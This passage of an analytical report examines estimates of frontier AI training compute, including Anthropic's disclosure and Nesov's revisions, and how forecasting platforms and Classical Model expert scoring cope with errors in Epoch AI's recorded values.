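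Anthropic's spending may help explain why outsiders guessed too high. Josh You reported in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilization, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $140 million, or 1.4% of that quarter's spending. An outsider who expected training runs to grow with the company's budget would have greatly overestimated their size. Kaplan wrote that compute remains essential for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, and Anthropic also needs it to serve customers.

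### How Nesov revised the estimate for Opus 4.x

Nesov had guessed that Anthropic initially trained its Opus 4.x models with about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If one of these models took less than 10²⁶, his guess for it was at least three times too high. After McCandlish's post, Nesov considered what would have to change for the model to have taken about a quarter as much compute, and published a new set of assumptions.

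| Assumption | Earlier guess | Revised guess |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 650 billion | 450 billion |
| Tokens per active parameter | 120 | 60 |
| Number format in training | 8-bit | 16-bit |
| Equivalent number of H100 chips | 50,000 | 25,000 |
| Utilization when serving users | 60–70% | About 40% |

The first two rows are enough to reproduce the earlier estimate. With 120 tokens for each of 650 billion active parameters, the model would have trained on 78 trillion tokens, and 6 × N × D gives 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With the revised values, it would have trained on 27 trillion tokens, which gives 7.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

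Nesov had earlier assumed that Anthropic trained in 8-bit arithmetic, partly because Nvidia had designed its upcoming Rubin chips to be especially fast at it. An H100 performs half as many operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic as in 8-bit, so switching to 16-bit and halving the number of chips cuts the total to a quarter. Nesov also lowered his estimate of how many tokens per parameter make the best use of a fixed amount of compute.

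The smaller model did not fit the evidence on Anthropic's profit margins, which Nesov had used to estimate the model's size. A smaller model is cheaper to serve, so at the same prices Anthropic should have earned more than that evidence suggested. A model half the size of the original estimate would fit only if Anthropic's chips ran at about 30% utilization when serving users. Nesov settled on about 40% utilization and a model roughly two-thirds the size of the original estimate.

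Other combinations of active parameters and training tokens would fit McCandlish's statement just as well. If Nesov had kept the original 650 billion active parameters, any number of training tokens below about 26 trillion would have brought the total under 10²⁶ FLOP. The revised figure is therefore a new guess that falls under the limit, and McCandlish's statement doesn't confirm it.

The disclosure also lowered Nesov's compute forecast for a model Anthropic has not yet trained. Nesov had expected the company's next very large pretraining run to take about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic and now expects about 1.5 × 10²⁷ in 16-bit. Both estimates fell by a factor of four, although McCandlish had not mentioned future models.

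### What the statement leaves open

McCandlish gave an upper limit for most of a group of models, without naming them. Models that took 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP would both fit. The word "most" also allows for exceptions, and the group includes smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5. Nesov thinks that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, may have exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP and that Opus 5.5 probably did too. Greenblatt's guess of around 10²⁷ for Mythos could therefore still be right.

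A model's total also depends on what Anthropic counted. Nesov suspects that Anthropic continued to pretrain some existing models instead of starting again, and that it may have made Opus 4.8 partly by distilling a Mythos model. If Anthropic counted only the new training, its total for such a model could be below 10²⁶ FLOP while Epoch AI's, which would include the original pretraining, was above it. McCandlish's clarification about reinforcement learning doesn't settle whether Anthropic counted the original pretraining or the compute used to generate synthetic data.

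McCandlish's statement also doesn't show that Epoch AI's records for Anthropic are too high. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list has five Claude models, and only Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, is above 10²⁶. All five came out in 2024 or 2025, so the statement doesn't cover them. The closed 2026 models in Costa's sample had no recorded values to compare with the statement. McCandlish also said that Anthropic doesn't know other developers' training figures, so the statement is weak evidence about OpenAI or Google.

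Epoch AI does not appear to have responded yet. The newest publication listed in its *Our latest work* is from December 3, the day before McCandlish's post. Even if Epoch AI accepts the statement in full, it may have no record to correct until Anthropic says which models were below the limit.

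## Forecasting questions resolved with outside compute estimates

Public forecasting platforms already score some forecasts of AI progress against outside estimates of training compute. The platforms have had to decide in advance what to do if a developer says nothing or an estimate changes, and an expert panel would have to do the same. Two of their questions, on how much compute GPT-5 took and whether anyone will train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2027, have detailed rules.

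### The Manifold market on GPT-5

*How much compute will be used to train GPT-5?* is a market on Manifold, a site where people bet on future events, mostly with play money. Traders bet on six ranges, and the prices serve as probabilities. The market resolves using the figure OpenAI reports or, if OpenAI reports none, the first credible estimate in Epoch AI's database. An estimate on the boundary between two ranges counts toward the higher one.

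The table shows the probabilities in June 2025, about two months before OpenAI released GPT-5. The log score, measured in nats, is the natural logarithm of the probability given to the range that turns out to be right. It is always zero or below, and closer to zero is better.

| Range (FLOP) | Probability | Log score if right | What would lead there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 × 10²⁵ | 1.1% | −4.5 | Any figure slightly below Epoch AI's later median |
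| 5 × 10²⁵ to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 10% | −2.3 | Epoch AI's later median |
| 1.5 × 10²⁶ to 4.5 × 10²⁶ | 28% | −1.3 | About as much compute as the hardware estimate for GPT-4.5 |
| 4.5 × 10²⁶ to 1.4 × 10²⁷ | 31% | −1.2 | The growth trend, starting from Grok-3 |
| 1.4 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁷ | 22% | −1.5 | 100 times GPT-4 |
| Above 4 × 10²⁷ | 7% | −2.7 | More than 190 times GPT-4 |

After the release, Epoch AI posted an estimate in a social media thread that covered both pretraining and reinforcement learning. The median was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and Epoch AI thought the total was probably below 10²⁶. It allowed for reinforcement learning to have taken anywhere from 10% to 200% as much compute as pretraining, a range that alone changes the total by a factor of 2.7. If pretraining took 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the total would be between 3.3 × 10²⁵ and 9 × 10²⁵, which are in different ranges of the market.

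Epoch AI's median is exactly on the boundary between the two lowest ranges, and the market's rule for ties puts it in the higher one. A forecaster who agreed with the market would therefore score −2.3. If the median were 4.9 × 10²⁵, the same forecaster would score −4.5. A 2% change in the estimate, which is uncertain by much more than that, would thus lower the score by ln(10 / 1.1), or about 2.2 nats. Rounding could also change the winning range. A record of 4.96 × 10²⁵ would appear as 5.0 × 10²⁵ in Epoch AI's list of large models, which gives only two digits, so the result would depend on which page the market's creator looked at.

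The answer also depends on how training compute is defined. If the total was 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and reinforcement learning compute fell anywhere in Epoch AI's range, pretraining took between 1.7 × 10²⁵ and 4.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so someone who counted only pretraining would always choose the lowest answer range.

The June 2025 copy of the market predates GPT-5, so it doesn't show how the market resolved. The rules refer to an estimate in Epoch AI's database, and a social media thread isn't a database record. Epoch AI's September 2025 article comparing GPT-5 with GPT-4.5 gave no FLOP figure for GPT-5 either. If the creator accepted the thread's median, the range given a 10% chance won.

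If Epoch AI is roughly right, traders would still deserve most of the market's poor score. They gave 88% to values above 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at least three times Epoch AI's median. They would lose 1.1 nats, relative to the score for the most popular range, for a real misjudgment of GPT-5's size. Whether they lost a further 2.2 nats would depend on which side of 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP the recorded value fell, and Epoch AI considers the true value equally likely to be on either side. A forecaster who shared that view and put half the probability on each of the two lowest ranges would score −0.7 either way.

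The traders had good reasons to expect a larger model. One of them started from Epoch AI's estimate for Grok-3, assumed that frontier compute doubled about every five months, and predicted around 10²⁷ FLOP, 20 times Epoch AI's later median estimate. OpenAI had also increased training compute about 100-fold with each numbered generation of GPT, and another such increase would have meant about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI broke with these trends because extra post-training had become a cheaper way to improve a model. Anthropic's models had been beating OpenAI's at coding, and OpenAI lacked the time and experimental compute to apply the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. The question therefore tested whether traders could foresee a change in OpenAI's strategy, and an expert who knew the compute of every existing model could easily have answered wrongly.

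The answer also depended on what OpenAI chose to call its models. Epoch AI thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt to develop a model called GPT-5. If OpenAI had used that name, the market would have been about GPT-4.5's compute, and the two conflicting estimates of it, 6.4 × 10²⁵ and about 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, fall in different ranges. In a thread, Epoch AI put GPT-4.5 above 10²⁶ FLOP, but that doesn't show which range is correct because the boundary is at 1.5 × 10²⁶.

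The ranges changed after betting began. Two of the original ranges, 5 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁶ and 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁶, overlapped. When a trader asked what would happen to a value in both, the creator replaced them with the present ranges. At least one person then sold their positions because the options no longer had the numbers they had bet on.

Reinforcement learning has made a second market hard to resolve. Traders on Manifold are betting on whether developers have begun to use more compute for fine-tuning than for pretraining. The market's creator reopened it in January 2026 because the answer was unclear, and offered to settle it early if someone produced FLOP figures from a 2025 run. One commenter suggested Grok 4 but called the evidence pretty weak. If the answer is still unclear at the end of 2026, the market will resolve as not applicable and nobody will win.

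### The RAND question on 10²⁷ FLOP

Forecasters answering the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) estimate the probability that a US organization will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 1, 2027, and the probability that a non-US organization will. The question opened on September 17, 2025, when the largest model in Epoch AI's records was Grok 4, at 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. At the usual growth rate, the largest run would reach the threshold in about five months.

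The administrators give a developer's direct statement precedence over an outside estimate. This works well if the developer names a model and gives a number, but less well with a remark like Sam McCandlish's about unnamed Claude models. If Epoch AI recorded Claude Mythos at 10²⁷ FLOP, the amount Ryan Greenblatt guessed, the administrators couldn't use that remark to overrule the estimate. A developer that counted only new training could also report a figure below 10²⁷ when the total under Epoch AI's definition was above it, and the administrators would use the lower figure. The rules also don't cover a disclosure that comes after the question has resolved. If the administrators resolved the question as "Yes" because Epoch AI recorded 1.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and the developer then reported 8 × 10²⁶, the administrators would have to decide whether to reverse the result.

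Epoch AI's confidence labels do not affect how the question resolves. A Speculative record of exactly 10²⁷ FLOP is enough for "Yes," even though the true value is as likely to be below the threshold as above it. Assuming lognormal errors, the chance that the true value for a record of 2 × 10²⁷ is below the threshold is about 15% if the label is Confident, 31% if Likely and 37% if Speculative. Ignoring the labels means the administrators don't have to judge the evidence themselves, but it also means forecasters do best by predicting the figure Epoch AI will publish, which may differ from the compute a developer will use. If Epoch AI revised a record from 9.9 × 10²⁶ to 10²⁷, the log score of a forecaster who gave "Yes" a probability of 81% would improve by about 1.45 nats.

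If a developer releases a model without a compute figure, the administrators wait for Epoch AI's estimate. When a model qualifies, they resolve the question as of the model's publication date and discard later forecasts. Suppose a developer released a model in March 2026 and Epoch AI estimated its compute at 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in November. Forecasts made in those eight months would not count, so nobody would gain or lose by guessing what Epoch AI was about to publish.

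The bigger problem is that Epoch AI may never publish an estimate for a model. The administrators can consult experts and other research groups only if Epoch AI has stopped estimating training compute. The rules don't cover the more likely case, in which Epoch AI still publishes estimates but has none for the model in question, as with the closed 2026 releases in Costa's sample. A developer could therefore pass 10²⁷ FLOP without any record of it by the closing date. If the administrators then resolved the question as "No," they would reward forecasters who had been wrong about the compute.

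A model must also have a publication date of May 31, 2027, or earlier. A company that finished training a model in April and released it in June would meet the condition in the question's title but not the one in its rules.

Finally, the administrators will void the question if a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP turns out to have been published before the question opened. The obvious candidate is Grok 4, whose true compute would have to be twice the recorded value. That is possible even within a Confident interval. But the chips would have had to run at 114% of their peak 16-bit speed to do that many operations in the chip-hours Epoch AI estimated, so xAI would have needed to do much of the training in faster 8-bit arithmetic. A change in Epoch AI's definition could also raise the totals of older models. If that lifted one US model over the threshold, the administrators would have to discard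 the forecasts about non-US organizations as well.

The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* put the mid-December 2025 consensus at 81% for a US organization and 55% for a non-US one. No developer's statement or Epoch AI record appears to have resolved the question since, and it is due to close in just under six months. Greenblatt's guess about Mythos can't resolve the question because the guess comes from neither Anthropic nor Epoch AI.

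Sempere (2023), in *AI safety forecasting questions*, suggested another approach, in which a council would give its best estimate of the largest training run at various dates from 2024 to 2050. A council could weigh conflicting evidence, like that for GPT-4.5, and answer without a database record. But forecasters would then have to predict the council's judgment as well as the compute.

### Results on Metaculus

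Metaculus, another forecasting site, has resolved some questions about large training runs. One of them, *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training*, covers several dates. A petaFLOPS-day is one day at 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. One copy of the page lists results of 31,700 and 321,000 petaFLOPS-days for two of the dates, or about 2.7 × 10²⁴ and 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

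The page doesn't make clear how well the forecasters did. For one date, one copy shows a median forecast of about 17,000 petaFLOPS-days, with the middle half of the combined forecast running from 7,700 to 37,300. It lists the final result as 321,000, nearly nine times the top of that range. A later copy on Metaculus shows the same forecast with a result of 13,500, close to the median. The forecasters' scores are identical in both copies, so the first may have displayed the answer for a different date. An analyst who relied on the first copy could wrongly conclude that the forecast was very inaccurate.

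The forecast was reasonably good on a related question about cost. Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be in the following* resolved at $178 million for one year. The median forecast was $128 million, and the middle half of the forecast ran from $60 million to $214 million.

Forecasters can also be right about compute but get no credit because the question is annulled. Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) asked whether the government would conclude before 2026 that a model had been trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters gave this a 90% chance, but Metaculus annulled the question on January 20, 2025, possibly because President Trump that day revoked an executive order with a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP. Four weeks later, xAI released Grok-3, which Epoch AI estimates took more than four times that much compute to train.

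### Compute questions in tournaments and expert panels

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) in 2022 with 169 participants, of whom 89 were experts and 80 were superforecasters, people who had done exceptionally well in earlier forecasting contests. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* quotes question 46 as "How much will be spent on compute in the largest AI experiment," with forecasts for the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. Question 47 asked for the lowest price of a processor's computing speed, in dollars per billion operations per second. An analyst would have to assume how long the chips would last and how fully the developer would use them to turn the two answers into a forecast of training compute.

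The median forecast of spending for the end of 2024 was $35 million among superforecasters and $60 million among experts. One team noted that training costs seemed to have stayed at around $10 million for several years. Another expected a shortage of data to limit the size of models, and thought GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla, a 2022 model from DeepMind. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, more than two months before the forecasts closed. If the leaked cost of $63 million is right, that run had already cost more than both median forecasts for the end of 2024.

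The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* covers 38 resolved questions but gives no result for spending on compute. The answer would depend heavily on whose cost estimate the institute used. Epoch AI's comments on GPT-4.5 suggest a cost approaching $500 million, far more than the leaked figure for GPT-4. The experts' median is closer to either figure, so the choice of estimate would change the size of the two groups' errors but not which group did better.

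On the questions that resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did not beat a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Such an extrapolation would have done badly on GPT-5. The institute also found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-term questions and their views on long-term risks. If that held for another panel, giving more weight to its best short-term forecasters would barely change its combined estimate of those risks.

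The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of 339 experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first three rounds, which covered general AI progress, scientific discovery, and adoption and social impact. None of the headline forecasts is about training compute. The closest are forecasts of AI's share of US electricity use and of private investment in AI.

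The panel has nevertheless had the same difficulties with outside estimates. The researchers asked about total investment "as reported by Our World in Data," which gives $130 billion for 2024. Our World in Data warns that its series probably underestimates the true total. Under the question's wording, experts should still predict the published number, even if they know about the missing investment.

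When a source revises its figures, a forecast can look more or less extreme, as happened with a question about work. Murphy and colleagues told the experts that generative AI assisted with 2% of US work hours, based on an economics paper. A new version of the paper gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and the researchers now use the midpoint, 4.1%. The median expert had predicted 18% by 2030, which is nine times the original figure but only a little over four times the revised one.

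No published study appears to have used training compute for seed questions in the Classical Model. The 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed all predate Epoch AI. The forecasting questions above are an imperfect guide to the results of such a study because nearly all of them concern future training runs, and many of the traders who misjudged GPT-5 might have estimated GPT-4's compute well.

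## Scoring an expert against an uncertain compute estimate

If an analyst uses compute estimates as the answers to seed questions, a good expert can fail the Classical Model's test and a bad one can pass it. Errors in the estimates lower the score of an expert who has independent evidence about the models, but hardly affect the score of one who has only read the database the estimates came from.

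### The calibration and information scores

Suppose an expert answers M seed questions, giving a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for each. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, with probabilities p₁ to p₄ of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The analyst counts how many answers fall in each range and divides by M to get the observed shares, s₁ to s₄. The mismatch between the observed shares and the stated probabilities is:

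r = 2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

A range that contains no answers adds nothing to the sum. If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, r approximately follows a standard distribution called chi-square with 3 degrees of freedom. The calibration score C is the probability of a mismatch at least this large:

C = P(χ²₃ ≥ r)

A perfect match gives a score of 1, but this can't happen with ten questions because the expected count in each outer range is half an answer. The best possible score is 0.83, for counts of 1, 4, 4 and 1, as Hanea and Nane (2021) point out in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*. Counts of 1, 5, 4 and 0 give r = 1.50 and a score of 0.68. Hanea and Nane also show that the chi-square distribution fits poorly with so few questions, and they advise against reading much into differences between scores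 above 0.05.

For the information score, let a, b and c be the base-10 logarithms of the expert's three values, L and U the ends of a background range on the same scale, and W its width, U − L. For one question:

I = 0.05 ln(0.05W/(a − L)) + 0.45 ln(0.45W/(b − a)) + 0.45 ln(0.45W/(c − b)) + 0.05 ln(0.05W/(U − c))

To find L and U, the analyst takes the lowest and highest values among all the experts' answers and the recorded value, then usually extends that range by 10% of its width at each end. The analyst averages I over all the questions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I, or zero if C is below the cutoff.

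Suppose the widest answers on the panel run from a hundredth of an expert's median to 100 times it. If the expert's 90% range extends a factor of 10 either side of the median, the information score would be 0.52. It would be 1.15 for a factor of 3 and 3.93 for a factor of 1.05. Cooke and Goossens (2008), in *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, note that experts can raise their information scores by choosing values close together. This usually lowers their calibration scores sharply, because more true values fall outside their ranges.

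### An expert with independent evidence

An expert may have learned about some models from people who worked on them, while Epoch AI estimated the same models' compute from benchmark scores. It is then reasonable to treat the recorded value as the true value multiplied by an error independent of the expert's own error.

Suppose the expert is perfectly calibrated about the true values and gives 90% ranges of a factor of 3 either way. In powers of ten, the expert's errors have a standard deviation of 0.29. If the record's error has a standard deviation of σ, the gap between the expert's median and the recorded value has a standard deviation of √(0.29² + σ²). The probability that the range contains the recorded value is then:

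P = 2Φ(0.477 / √(0.29² + σ²)) − 1

Here 0.477 is the base-10 logarithm of 3, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The table uses values of σ implied by Epoch AI's confidence labels. The last column comes from adding up the probabilities of all possible counts for ten questions.

| Answers used | σ | Range contains the answer | Chance of a calibration score below 0.05 |
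|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 0 | 90% | 3% |
| Confident records | 0.29 | 76% | 19% |
| Likely records | 0.61 | 52% | 71% |
| Speculative records | 0.91 | 38% | 92% |

With ten Likely records, about five recorded values should fall outside the expert's ranges. Typical counts would be 3, 2, 3 and 2, which give r = 10.6 and a calibration score of 0.014. If the same expert would have scored 0.68 against the true values, errors in the records have cut the expert's weight by a factor of almost 50. With a cutoff of 0.05, the expert would get no weight. Luck also matters a lot with so few questions, since one fewer miss (counts of 2, 3, 3 and 2) would raise the score to 0.10.

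These figures may be too pessimistic for Confident records, many of which seem more accurate than their label requires. If half of them were within 20% of the true value, the expert's ranges would contain the recorded value 87% of the time, close to the ideal 90%.

### An expert who shares the estimator's evidence

Epoch AI's intervals are centered on the recorded value, so they treat the true value as the recorded value multiplied by an error.

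An expert who has read the same papers and leaks as Epoch AI's staff might reach nearly the same estimates. For ten records labeled Likely, this expert might honestly give 90% ranges that extend a factor of 10 either side of the median. If the labels are right, the ranges contain the true value 90% of the time, so the expert is calibrated. But all ten contain the recorded value, because it is always close to the expert's median.

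A second panelist has memorized the database and gives ranges of only 5% either way, which also contain every recorded value. If half the recorded values are slightly above each panelist's median and half slightly below, both panelists have counts of 0, 5, 5 and 0, so both get r = 2.1 and a calibration score of 0.55.

An answer exactly equal to the median counts in the range below it. If the memorizer gave the recorded values themselves as medians, the counts would be 0, 10, 0 and 0, and the score would be about 0.001. The memorizer can avoid this by lowering half of the medians by 1%.

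Since the two calibration scores are equal, no cutoff can exclude the memorizer and keep the honest expert. Their relative weights then depend only on their information scores. With the background range from the earlier example, the memorizer scores 3.93 and the honest expert 0.52, so the memorizer gets 7.6 times as much weight. Yet for a Likely record, a range of 5% either way contains the true value only about 3% of the time. If the developers disclosed all ten true values, the memorizer could easily have counts of 5, 0, 0 and 5, which would give a calibration score of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁰.

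Asking more questions wouldn't separate the two panelists either. Ranges that never miss eventually indicate poor calibration, but the score would take 38 questions to fall below 0.05, and it would fall equally for both. An employee who knew the true values to within 5% would instead miss about 97% of the recorded values.

Most experts have some evidence of their own and share some with Epoch AI, so scoring a single panel can both underrate knowledge and reward memorization.

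### Averaging over possible true values

One way to account for uncertainty in the recorded values is to average the expert's calibration score over many possible sets of answers. For each set, the analyst draws a possible true value for each of the ten questions from the record's stated interval, then calculates the score.

This works very well against the memorizer. For ten Likely records, the honest expert with ranges of a factor of 10 would average about 0.44, the same as a calibrated expert scored against true values. The memorizer would average less than one millionth.

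Averaging over draws further disadvantages an expert with independent evidence, because the recorded value already contains one error and each draw adds another. For Likely records, the expert's factor-of-3 ranges would contain 40% of the draws, compared with 52% of the recorded values. To contain 90% of the draws, the expert would need factor-of-31 ranges. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018) prove a general version of this result in *Properization*. If an analyst averages a proper score over errors centered on the observed answer, forecasters score best by adding the same error to their own distributions.

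*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) avoids counting the error twice by calculating the distribution of the true value given the observed one. To do this, the analyst needs to know how the true values are spread and how large the errors are. Suppose the models typically took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and their true values vary as much as the errors in Likely records. If one model is recorded at 10²⁶, the best estimate of its true value is about 3.2 × 10²⁵, halfway back to the typical value on a logarithmic scale. If the analyst picked the wrong typical value, every such estimate would shift.

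Naveau and Bessac prove that, for any given forecast, their averaged score has the same expected value as a score against the truth. The proof doesn't cover an expert whose forecast reflects private evidence about a particular model. The analyst's draws aren't based on that evidence, so an expert who correctly believes that a record is far too high will still look wrong.

### Correcting for the expected error

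An analyst can also score the expert against the recorded value and subtract the penalty that the record's error is expected to cause. Naveau and Bessac describe a correction of this kind by Ferro for the logarithmic score. If the expert's forecast is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation τ, the recorded value is y and the record's error has a standard deviation of σ, all in powers of ten, the corrected penalty is:

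ln τ + ((y − μ)² − σ²) / (2τ²) + a constant

For the expert with factor-of-3 ranges and Likely records, the squared gap between μ and y averages 0.454. Subtracting σ² = 0.370 leaves 0.084, the average squared gap the expert would have against the true values. Unlike averaging over draws, this correction gives the expert credit for independent evidence.

But the correction removes only the average effect of the errors. The scores still vary so much from question to question that an analyst would need about 29 times as many questions to measure the expert's performance as precisely as with true values. The correction also applies to each question's score, so an analyst can't simply subtract it from the Classical Model's calibration score, which depends on counts across all the questions.

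The correction can also reward experts for stating ranges that are too narrow if the labels overstate the error in the estimates. Suppose half of the Confident records are within 20% of the truth, but the analyst subtracts the error that the label implies. An expert whose honest range is a factor of 3 would then get the best average score by stating a factor of 1.6.

For yes-or-no questions, such as whether a model took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, give a similar correction. Let S(yes) and S(no) be the expert's ordinary scores for each outcome. Let e₁ be the chance that the record says no when the truth is yes, and e₀ the chance that it says yes when the truth is no. If the record says yes, the corrected score is:

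((1 − e₀) × S(yes) − e₁ × S(no)) / (1 − e₁ − e₀)

Suppose both error rates are 20%, and the ordinary score is 1 minus the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. An expert who says 90% would ordinarily score 0.99 if the truth is yes and 0.19 if it is no. The corrected score is 1.26 if the recorded answer is yes and −0.08 if it is no. When the truth is yes, these occur 80% and 20% of the time, so the corrected score averages 0.99, the same as the ordinary score.

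The two error rates are hard to find. A model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could easily be recorded on the wrong side of the threshold, while one trained with 10²⁷ is much less likely to be, so a single pair of rates won't fit both. *Replication Markets* (2020), which applies the method to forecasts about scientific claims, describes finding a substitute answer with known error rates as the remaining challenge. It estimates the substitute from the participants' own predictions. If a panel did this for compute, an error shared by most members could become part of the answer.

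Leaving such errors uncorrected is especially risky with logarithmic scores. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) proves that when some recorded answers are wrong, forecasters no longer do best by stating their true probabilities. If one answer in ten is wrong at random, a forecaster who is 99.9% sure would score best on average by saying about 90%. Saying 99.9% would lose them 6.9 nats on each such question with a wrong recorded answer.

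### Widening the expert's range

The analyst can add the record's error to the expert's range instead of changing the answer. Brehmer and Gneiting suggest this for noisy observations. The expert still predicts the true value, and the analyst adds the noise before comparing the prediction with the observation.

An expert's range of a factor of 3 widens to a factor of 4.7 for a Confident record, 13 for a Likely one and 37 for a Speculative one. Each widened range contains the recorded value 90% of the time, so widening restores the calibration score the expert would get against true values. The analyst needs to know only the size of the record's error, provided that error is independent of the expert's.

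Widening the ranges doesn't solve the problem of memorization, because the memorizer's ranges already contain every recorded value. It also hides ordinary overconfidence. Suppose another expert knows as much as the first but claims to be accurate to within 5%. For Likely records, the analyst would widen this expert's ranges to a factor of 10, and they would contain the recorded value 86% of the time. Ten questions are too few to distinguish 86% from 90%, even though the ranges this expert stated would contain the true value only 6% of the time.

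The overconfident expert would also get a higher information score, at 3.93 versus 1.15 with the original ranges and 0.52 versus 0.43 with the widened ones. Widening therefore removes most of the penalty for giving ranges that are too narrow but still leaves a reward for doing so.

### Dropping uncertain records

The simplest remedy is to use only Confident records. Compared with using Likely records, this would reduce the chance that the expert with independent evidence gets a calibration score below 0.05 from 71% to 19%. It requires no assumption about how the expert's errors relate to Epoch AI's, but it depends on the labels being right. Some Confident records may be badly wrong, as the twelvefold disagreement over Llama 3.2 1B shows. The memorizer would still do well, because a range of 5% either way contains the recorded value as reliably for Confident models as for Likely ones.

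The analyst also loses test questions. Hanea and Nane recommend at least 15 when a panel has no more than 35 target questions. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* cites an estimate by Bolger and Rowe that detecting a difference of 0.1 between two experts' calibration would take 1,546 judgments. No panel could ask that many questions, but by that estimate ten or fifteen can reveal little.

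With only five questions, the test penalizes misses very lightly. An expert who misses two of them, one on each side, can score 0.33, while one who misses four out of ten, the same rate, can score at most 0.10. An analyst who drops half the questions therefore gets more reliable answers but may be unable to tell a fairly poor expert from a good one.

### When errors leave the ranking intact

An analyst might reasonably use the estimates without correction. The Classical Model uses scores mainly to compare experts, and everyone on the panel is scored against the same recorded values. If errors in those values lower all the scores together, the best expert may still have the highest score.

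A record error that lowers one expert's score by a factor of 50 could leave many rankings unchanged, because the differences between experts are often much larger. In *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation*, Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2019) examined 49 studies and found that the best and worst calibration scores in a study generally differed by a factor of at least 10,000. They also tested whether luck could explain the differences by shuffling the answers among each panel's members 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels, whereas luck alone would produce two or three such cases.

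There is also a mathematical argument for experts' single best guesses. Suppose two experts guess x₁ and x₂, the recorded value is y, and the analyst compares their squared errors, with everything in logarithms:

(x₁ − y)² − (x₂ − y)² = x₁² − x₂² − 2y(x₁ − x₂)

The recorded value appears only in the last term, where it isn't squared. If its error averages zero whatever the experts knew, the error doesn't affect the average difference between their scores. *On Testing Equal Conditional Predictive Ability Under Measurement Error* (Hoga and Dimitriadis, 2021) proves that this works only for forecasts of a mean, scored with squared error or a related family of measures. The paper applies this result to forecasts of US economic growth, which statisticians can only estimate, and they often revise their estimates. Forecasts made one quarter ahead should be better than those made four quarters ahead,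 and the evidence for this was stronger when growth was measured more accurately.

The Classical Model asks for percentiles, however, and Hoga and Dimitriadis prove that errors in the answers can change the ranking of percentile forecasts. Sometimes the errors only make the better expert harder to spot. For example, two experts might both give ranges of a factor of 3, though the second knows only enough to justify a factor of 10. The first expert's ranges would contain the true value 90% of the time and the second's 57%. Scored against Likely records with independent errors, they would contain the recorded value only 52% and 42% of the time. The better expert is still ahead on average, but a ten-question test will often rank the two in the wrong order.

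The ranking can also reverse. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that errors in the answers generally favor wider forecasts. The table shows typical results on ten questions for two equally knowledgeable experts, one who gives honest ranges of a factor of 3 and one who gives ranges of a factor of 13.

| Answers used | Expert's range | Counts | Calibration | Information | Product |
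|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values | Factor of 3 | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.68 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| True values | Factor of 13 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Likely records | Factor of 3 | 3, 2, 3, 2 | 0.014 | 1.15 | 0.016 |
| Likely records | Factor of 13 | 1, 5, 4, 0 | 0.68 | 0.43 | 0.29 |

Scoring against the true values gives the honest expert over three times as much weight as the expert with needlessly wide ranges. Scoring against the records instead gives the expert with needlessly wide ranges about 18 times as much weight as the honest one.

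Records can also share an error. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* shows that the calibration score is too harsh when the questions are positively dependent, and that a single shared anomaly can give a perfectly calibrated expert a very low score. Suppose ten records all leave out reinforcement learning that accounted for half of the true compute. An expert who correctly included it and gave ranges of a factor of 3 would typically have counts of 3, 6, 1 and 0, and a calibration score of 0.011. An expert who also left it out could score 0.68. The confidence labels would not reveal the shared error, because an error of a factor of 2 is within even a Confident interval.

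Rankings are also unreliable when experts answer different questions. If one expert answered ten questions based on Confident records and an equally good expert answered ten based on Likely ones, the first would average about 2.4 misses and the second about 4.8. Letting experts skip models they don't know could therefore penalize those who attempt the poorly documented ones.

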